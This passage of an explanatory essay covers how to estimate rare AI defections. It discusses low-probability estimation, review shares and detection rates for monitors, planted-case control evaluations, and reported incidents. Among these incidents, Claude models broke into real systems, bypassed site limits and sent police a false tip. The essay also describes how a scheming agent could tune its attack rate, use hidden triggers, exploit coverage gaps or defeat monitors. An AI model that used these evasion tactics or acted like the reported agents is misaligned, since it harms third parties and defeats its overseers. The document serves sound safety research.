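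The Alignment Research Center proposed making the estimate by modelling the network layer by layer. The tester describes the possible inputs with a probability distribution, such as a multivariate bell curve with a given mean and covariance. They then find the bell curve that best describes the activations in the next layer, and repeat this until they can calculate the probability that the detector fires at the last layer. If the detector fires only when 20 independent features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or one in 10^40, which is far too rare to find by sampling.

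The independence assumption is also the weak point of this approach. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a layer-by-layer model does not track where the first one came from, so it treats them as separate coin tosses and puts the probability of agreement at 50%. The organisation called its framework fundamentally flawed for reasons like this and acknowledged that its experiments had not yet beaten importance sampling.

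Wu and Hilton published those experiments later in 2024. They estimated how often a small transformer, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular word as the most probable next one when given random inputs of a specified kind. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing. One of the new methods split each set of activations into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combined every part with every remainder, which in principle turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion. It did better than ordinary sampling, but a form of importance sampling that searched for inputs that produce the word did better still.

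That ranking now looks less reliable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest words, because the search had found no input that produced them. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the event in steps through the space of activations, was less biased. Which method is best depends on how serious each kind of error is. If underestimates are much worse, as they probably are for a tester looking for catastrophic behaviour, the method that recombines activations is best.

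In 2025 the Alignment Research Center made beating random sampling its central goal, according to its *ARC progress update* (2025). The work relies on a conjecture that if one can estimate a quantity by random sampling, one can estimate it at least as well from a network's structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls this the matching sampling principle.

The organisation has since done this for one class of networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using about as much computation as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than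 1/N to within 30%.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. The method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make much more complicated departures important. The Alignment Research Center expects that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder. Its eventual plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to train a model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. This would need an estimator that stays accurate even when training pushes the model towards whatever the estimator misses.

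### An agent that chooses its own rate

A forecast from elicitation probabilities assumes that the riskiest queries in use will be more extreme versions of the riskiest ones in the test. This is reasonable when failures have a common cause, such as wordings that weaken the model's tendency to refuse, but failures from a deliberate policy may not follow the same curve. Suppose the model in the worked example also always defects on one input in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss that input, leaving the fitted line unchanged. The forecast for the riskiest query in a million would still be 6.5%, but the true figure would be 100%. Extreme value theory describes the far end of a distribution, but testers can't use it to check whether their sample has reached that end.

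Suppose the agent defects at random with probability one in a million on every task, as in the running example. Every task is equally risky, so there is no tail to extrapolate, and ordinary sampling will almost certainly find nothing. But importance sampling could work well. Once the altered model produces a defection, the tester can calculate how likely the original model was to do the same thing, because the weights use the original's probabilities. The agent could lower that probability only by recognising the test and making defection less likely on that input, not by behaving well in the runs the tester watches.

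The difficulty is building an altered model that defects in the same way. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it help users who ask for something harmful, but an agent that plants a security hole acts against a user whose request was harmless. Yang and colleagues' method needs a measurable signal to train towards, and a tester who doesn't know what form the sabotage would take has no obvious signal to use. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful outputs that the judge fails to recognise. The judge would count such outputs as harmless however often the altered model produced them.

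The agent could also defect only when a calculation on the details of the task, such as the digits of a file's checksum, gives one particular result out of a million possible ones. This would look random to an observer, but it would in effect be a rare trigger, and each task would have an elicitation probability of practically zero or practically one. Sampling outputs on a task that doesn't set off the trigger would correctly give an estimate near zero, and a search through the inputs would find no intermediate probabilities to guide it. Researchers could hope to detect the calculation and estimate how often it leads to defection only by examining the model's internals, and nobody has yet produced such an estimate for a trained language model.

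Even an accurate estimate for the test distribution might miss a danger. The Alignment Research Center considers an agent that expects to receive a particular input in the future, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it thinks someone will eventually solve. A tester who can't produce the solution can't include it in the tests, so the estimate would miss any misbehaviour the solution triggers. The organisation says the estimate must therefore use everything the agent knows about the inputs it will receive. It regards this as an unsolved problem closely related to getting a model to reveal what it knows.

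For now, these methods are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. A tester who finds a harmful output and calculates that the original model would produce it once in a million runs has strong evidence of a problem without having to run the model a million times. A low estimate is much weaker evidence of safety when the agent may be choosing how often it misbehaves. None of these experiments used a model that deliberately kept its failure rate low. A developer could fill that gap by training a model to defect once in a million runs, then asking testers who know neither the rate nor the form of the defection to estimate the rate.

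## How can one estimate how often a deployed agent would be caught?

A developer who can't rule out rare defections before release can still look for them afterwards, by reviewing what the agent did. Reviewers, who may be people or AI monitors, catch a defection only if they look at the task and recognise what happened. The *review share*, a, is the fraction of deployed tasks they look at. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that they recognise a defection when they review it. If they choose tasks at random, they catch each defection with probability ad, and the chance of at least one catch in N tasks is

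1 − (1 − pad)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Npad).

In the running example, the agent defects about ten times in 10 million tasks. If reviewers look at 1% of the tasks and recognise 80% of the defections they see, they will catch 0.08 defections on average and have a 7.7% chance of catching at least one. If they look at every task, they will catch eight on average and have a 99.97% chance of catching at least one.

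Reviewers need 1/(ad) defections on average to catch one. All but the last of these escape, so the average number of uncaught defections before the first catch is

1/(ad) − 1 = (1 − ad)/(ad).

With 1% of tasks reviewed, this is 124. The agent defects once per million tasks, so the first catch takes 125 million tasks on average, more than 12 times the planned deployment.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Chance of catching any of about ten defections | Average number uncaught before the first catch |
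|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 124 |
| 10% | 55% | 11.5 |
| 25% | 86% | 4 |
| 50% | 98% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 99.97% | 0.25 |

To have a 95% chance of catching the agent at least once, reviewers need three expected catches, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, which means reviewing 37.5% of the tasks. Even with that much review, an agent that defected only once during the deployment would have a 70% chance of escaping.

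If reviewers find nothing, they can rearrange the formula to get an upper bound of 3/(Nad) on the defection rate. This works out to an average of at most 375 defections across the 10 million tasks if they reviewed 1% of them, or 3.75 if they reviewed them all.

### Uneven review and shared blind spots

The formula uses one review share for all defections, but companies review some kinds of work much more than others. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two AI monitors for use inside the company. One, which read both prompts and outputs, sampled 25% of the actions in the most common agent programs but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Long tasks improve coverage. At the 25% rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one action from a task with ten.

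Suppose reviewers check every task in one part of a company, which does 90% of the work, and 0.2% of the tasks in the rest. Overall, they review about 90% of tasks. If ten defections are spread evenly over the work, reviewers will almost certainly catch at least one. If all ten fall in the thinly reviewed part, the chance of catching any is 1.6%. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in Anthropic's coverage, but thinks Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them. On that view, the gaps lower the detection rate by a fixed amount and don't give the agent a safe place to misbehave.

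Misses can also be correlated. A detection rate of 80% might mean that reviewers have an 80% chance of recognising any defection, or that they always recognise four kinds of defection out of five and never the fifth. If the agent sticks to one kind, picked at random from the five, the chance of catching it under full review drops from 99.97% to 80%. The average number of uncaught defections before the first catch is then infinite, because one time in five the agent is never caught. At a 1% review share, the chance of catching it barely changes (7.6% instead of 7.7%), because most defections are never reviewed.

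Users and victims may also notice some defections. If they independently noticed 5% of them, the chance of catching the agent with 1% of tasks reviewed would rise from 7.7% to about 44%, so even slightly observant users would contribute more than the reviewers. But it isn't safe to assume that they would notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that when Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises in 2026, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins.

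### False alarms

Reviewing every task also means reviewing 10 million harmless ones. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will raise 10,000 false alarms alongside the 8 real cases, so only about one alarm in 1,250 will be real. A person spending ten minutes on each alarm would need about 1,700 hours to check them all, which is most of a working year. For at least half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the 10 million harmless tasks.

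Reviewing fewer tasks doesn't improve this ratio, because it reduces real catches in the same proportion. Companies instead filter the alarms in further stages. In Anthropic's pipeline, the monitor that read prompts and outputs flagged about 1% of internal traffic. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool picked out around 30 cases a week for a researcher. At these rates, 10 million tasks would produce 100,000 alarms, and 5,000 would remain after the second stage.

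A defection is caught only if every stage picks it up. If the monitor flags 90% of defections, the filter keeps 80% of those, and a person recognises 90% of the ones that remain, the overall detection rate is about 65%. The Mythos Preview report describes a failure at the second stage. The model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline didn't pass them on to researchers. The company thinks this was because the filter was focused on more dangerous behaviour.

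Human reviewers can also miss real cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer who has seen a thousand false alarms in a row has good reason to expect another, and may check a real case less carefully.

### Measuring the detection rate with planted cases

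The detection rate is hard to estimate from real misbehaviour, because nobody knows how much of it the reviewers missed. In *control evaluations*, testers therefore create the misbehaviour themselves. They tell a model to do something harmful during an ordinary task, train one to do so, or fabricate records of misbehaviour. They then mix these cases with harmless work and count how many the reviewers notice. An agent's ability to recognise tests matters less here than in an ordinary safety test, because the testers don't have to wait for the agent to misbehave of its own accord.

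The number of planted cases that reviewers catch comes from a sample, so their miss rate needs an upper bound. If they catch all 50 of 50 planted cases, their miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If they catch all 10 of 10, it could be as high as 26%, and getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 planted cases with no misses. If they catch 40 of 50, the best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but it could be as low as about 68%. Planted cases written from the same few templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, because their results are correlated.

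How precisely a developer needs to know d depends on how they will use the estimate. If every task is reviewed and ten defections are expected, a detection rate of 68% still gives a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. If a single defection would be a disaster, the difference between a rate of 80% and one of 68% matters more, because it raises the chance of missing that defection from 20% to 32%.

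Anthropic tested two versions of its prompt-and-output monitor on several kinds of material. The later version reasoned before giving its verdict:

| Material | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Secret harmful side tasks in a benchmark, with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Records that staff made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
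| Internal records showing reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version caught every artificial record, but only five of the seven internal ones. Seven cases are too few to show that the difference is real, because they are compatible with any detection rate from 34% upwards.

Testing the monitor alone leaves out the later stages, so the company also put the five records from the internal exercise into a real day's traffic. The second stage flagged four of them for the researchers. The detection rate was 80%, as in the running example, but with only five cases the true rate could again be as low as 34%. This small test is closer to what a developer needs to know than a high score for the monitor alone, and it would be easy to repeat with 50 cases.

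Testers can also plant whole misaligned models. Anthropic has run four exercises in which auditors examined models that colleagues had deliberately made misaligned. The first three audits succeeded. The fourth missed a model that put flaws into code only after it had been used several times with the same memory file, but the company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. Monitoring a deployed agent can therefore catch misbehaviour that a test before release missed, provided it occurs in work that someone reviews.

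### Are planted cases too easy?

A planted case may be easier to catch than a real one. Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and they probably designed the monitor with the same kinds in mind. Anthropic also notes that its benchmarks put the secret task in the model's prompt, which may make the model more likely to mention it than if the aim came from training. A model with harmful aims could also let itself be caught so that developers would trust their monitors too much. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Mythos Preview but can't rule it out.

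Real agents can also choose when to act. When the company told Mythos Preview to attempt a secret task only if it was confident of success, the model attempted only one task in the benchmark and completed it unnoticed about 35% of the time. Its usual rate was about 4%, even in runs with long written reasoning. But the same instruction made the model less successful on a second benchmark, so the first result may have been luck.

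The detection rate also depends on the length of the record. On a set of difficult cases, the later monitor caught 87% when it saw only the case itself and 63% when a long stretch of harmless work came first. A deployed agent's records can run for many hours, so a detection rate measured on short ones will probably be too high.

The simplest correction is to assume a lower detection rate. Whether that rescues the conclusion depends on how many defections there are to catch. With every task reviewed:

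| Assumed detection rate | Chance of a catch with about ten defections | Chance of a catch with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 80% |
| 40% | 98% | 40% |
| 10% | 63% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who measured an 80% detection rate on planted cases could assume a real rate of only 40% and still be nearly sure of catching an agent at least once if it defects ten times. Assuming a lower rate works as long as the developer can justify some minimum above zero. The developer can't do that if the agent may have found a form of misbehaviour that reviewers never recognise, since for that form the rate would be zero.

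Developers can look for a lower bound on the catch rate by having experts create the hardest cases they can. If the experts are more skilled than the agent and know more about the monitor, it should catch them less often than it would catch the agent. A staff member from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring. A later monitor handled about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies but caught almost none of the cases that used the best strategy. When AI models wrote the attacks, with varying amounts of information about that strategy, the monitor handled 14 of the 15 groups of attacks.

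This exercise therefore supports a lower bound on the catch rate that is close to zero, which is too low to be useful. To get a better figure, the company has to argue that the model would not find the best strategy on its own or would not use it consistently. That argument is plausible for Mythos Preview, but it is a judgement about what that model knows and can do, and planted cases can't show whether it holds for the next model.

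Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. In a footnote, it considers a model with n good opportunities that sets its attack rate to maximise the chance of attacking exactly once. The best rate is 1/n, which for large n gives only a 37% chance of exactly one attack, so Anthropic correctly concludes that the model will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. But the chance of no attack is also about 37%, so among models that attacked at all, 58% would attack only once. The footnote therefore doesn't support the claim about repeated attacks, although Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate so precisely. A cautious developer should use the last column of the table.

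### Planted faults in software and planted images at airports

Software engineers have long planted faults in a program to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose they plant 50, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them, along with 20 real faults. If both kinds are equally likely to be found, the 20 are 80% of the real faults, so the program had 25 and 5 remain. If real faults are only half as likely to be found, the 20 are 40% of them, so the program had 50 and 30 remain, six times the first estimate.

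This method, called *fault seeding*, is little help when testers find no real faults. Dividing zero by 80% still gives zero, so the developer has to use an upper bound like 3/(Nad) instead. Fault seeding is also biased towards easy faults, because a person who has to invent 50 of them tends to produce simple slips, while the faults that survive in a finished program are the ones that earlier checks missed. Review of an agent has the same bias if the agent's training has already penalised every kind of misbehaviour that was easy to spot.

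In *threat image projection*, airport software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-ray pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. The software then tells the screener that the image was artificial. The method's advantage over fault seeding is that it measures people during normal work, with the usual time pressure and stream of harmless bags. Anthropic's test with five records in a day's traffic had the same design.

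Planted images also make threats less rare. People tend to miss what they're searching for more often when it hardly ever appears, so a screener who sees an artificial weapon every day has a reason to keep looking. The measured detection rate applies to real threats only while the planting continues and only if real threats look like the planted ones. Smugglers may choose objects or ways of packing them that the image library doesn't include. The images also test only how well screeners read the picture, not whether a colleague who opens the bag will find what is inside.

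Neither comparison is exact for AI monitors. Monitors don't get bored, although the people who check their alarms do. A monitor can also repeat the same mistake on every copy of a task, so its misses are less likely to be independent than those of a thousand different screeners.

### The review of 141,000 test runs

Reviews of real AI systems give some idea of these numbers in practice. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

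Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2 in 100,000, with an exact 95% interval from 0.4 to 6 in 100,000. The incidents spanned six runs, because one target was attacked in four of them, so a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had a 64% chance of containing none of the six. If each incident had been a single run, the chance would have been about 80%. A reviewer who found no incidents in such a sample would probably have reported that nothing was wrong.

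The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies, because the runs were not independent. All three incidents happened in misconfigured environments built by one outside partner. The four runs against the same target repeated one exercise, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. This kind of incident couldn't occur in an exercise that was sealed off. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how many environments were set up wrongly than of a fixed chance of failure per run.

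The runs also differed from ordinary use. The models had instructions to break into a computer system, and ran without the safeguards that the company adds to released models. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each of the runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The rate of 2 in 100,000 therefore can't be used to estimate that 10 million ordinary tasks would produce 200 break-ins.

In August, the company found a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. This incident had gone unnoticed because of the review share in the formula, not the detection rate. The share was below 100%, and nobody knew it.

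The wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed about 77 working years to review them at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again, which works like a small test with planted cases. But finding all four is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like.

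Widening the search lowered the rate per run nearly 3,000-fold, from 6 in 141,006 to 7 in 481 million, because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. A reported rate is of little use without a description of what the denominator includes.

Recognising a failure also involves judging what kind it is. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. One of Anthropic's newer monitors made a similar mistake when the company replayed the incidents. It caught all but the most worrying one, which it missed because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment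 was simulated.

### How long misbehaviour goes unnoticed

The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic found the first three in late July, though the earliest dated from April, and it didn't find the January incident until August. The company says it had been monitoring its internal coding agents but had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It reviewed some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran only automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

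Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four further kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

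NDTV's *How Anthropic AI Bot's False Murder Tip Troubled US Cops* reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police hadn't raised the alarm themselves because their website had marked the tip as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The transcript suggests that it was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, so this case counts as a failure but not a defection.

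A delay adds to the number of uncaught acts, because the agent keeps working until someone reacts. If the running example's 10 million tasks take a year, the agent defects ten times in that year, or about twice in the 72 days between the tip and its discovery. Under full review, only 0.25 defections escape on average before reviewers catch one. A 72-day delay would add about two more, so faster review would prevent more defections than a better monitor would. If the agent did 10 million tasks a day, the same delay would add about 720.

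After these discoveries, the company cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The cases it described can't be turned into a failure rate without a count of all comparable runs. A much larger number was reported in September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody can tell whether that is a high rate without knowing how many runs the companies searched and how many of the incidents turned out to be harmless.

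### What monitoring in use has found

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about Mythos Preview, reports rates from monitoring the model inside Anthropic. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in fewer than 0.0002%. In 10 million outputs, that would mean fewer than 1,000 cases of the first kind and fewer than 20 of each of the other two. These rates include only the cases the monitors recognised. If they recognised only 80% of cases, the true limits would be a quarter higher, and if they recognised 10%, the limits would be ten times as high.

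Anthropic reports that its pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's internal use, and several instances of dishonesty that nothing else had detected. The instances of dishonesty are good evidence that the pipeline adds to the other checks. They also suggest that the other checks miss a fair amount, but they don't show how much both the pipeline and the other checks missed.

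Monitors usually look for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has described to them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find failures that nobody had listed. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that the user had become more upset or frustrated, then considered whether the model had done something to cause it. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the model's code deleted whole rows of data. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained.

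Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and reviewers who can read 1% of all conversations choose only from those, they will find about 1.9 times as many violations as they would in a random sample. In the running example, this would raise the chance of a catch from 7.7% to about 14%, if defections upset users as often as other violations do. A well-hidden security hole, however, would not upset the user. The judges did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but these were in conversations where the mood had worsened.

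OpenAI tested the judges on a test set with a larger share of bad behaviour than real traffic contains. This makes the detection rate practical to measure, but it understates the share of flags that would be false in real use. Suppose a judge flags 80% of conversations that contain violations and 1% of harmless ones. Nearly 99% of its flags will be correct if half the test conversations contain violations, but fewer than 1% will be correct in real traffic if one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation.

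Sheahan also found that newer models were better judges. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, which was released only about a year earlier and was not good enough for the job. A company that keeps its records can therefore search them again with a better monitor and catch misbehaviour it missed the first time, though the harm may already be done.
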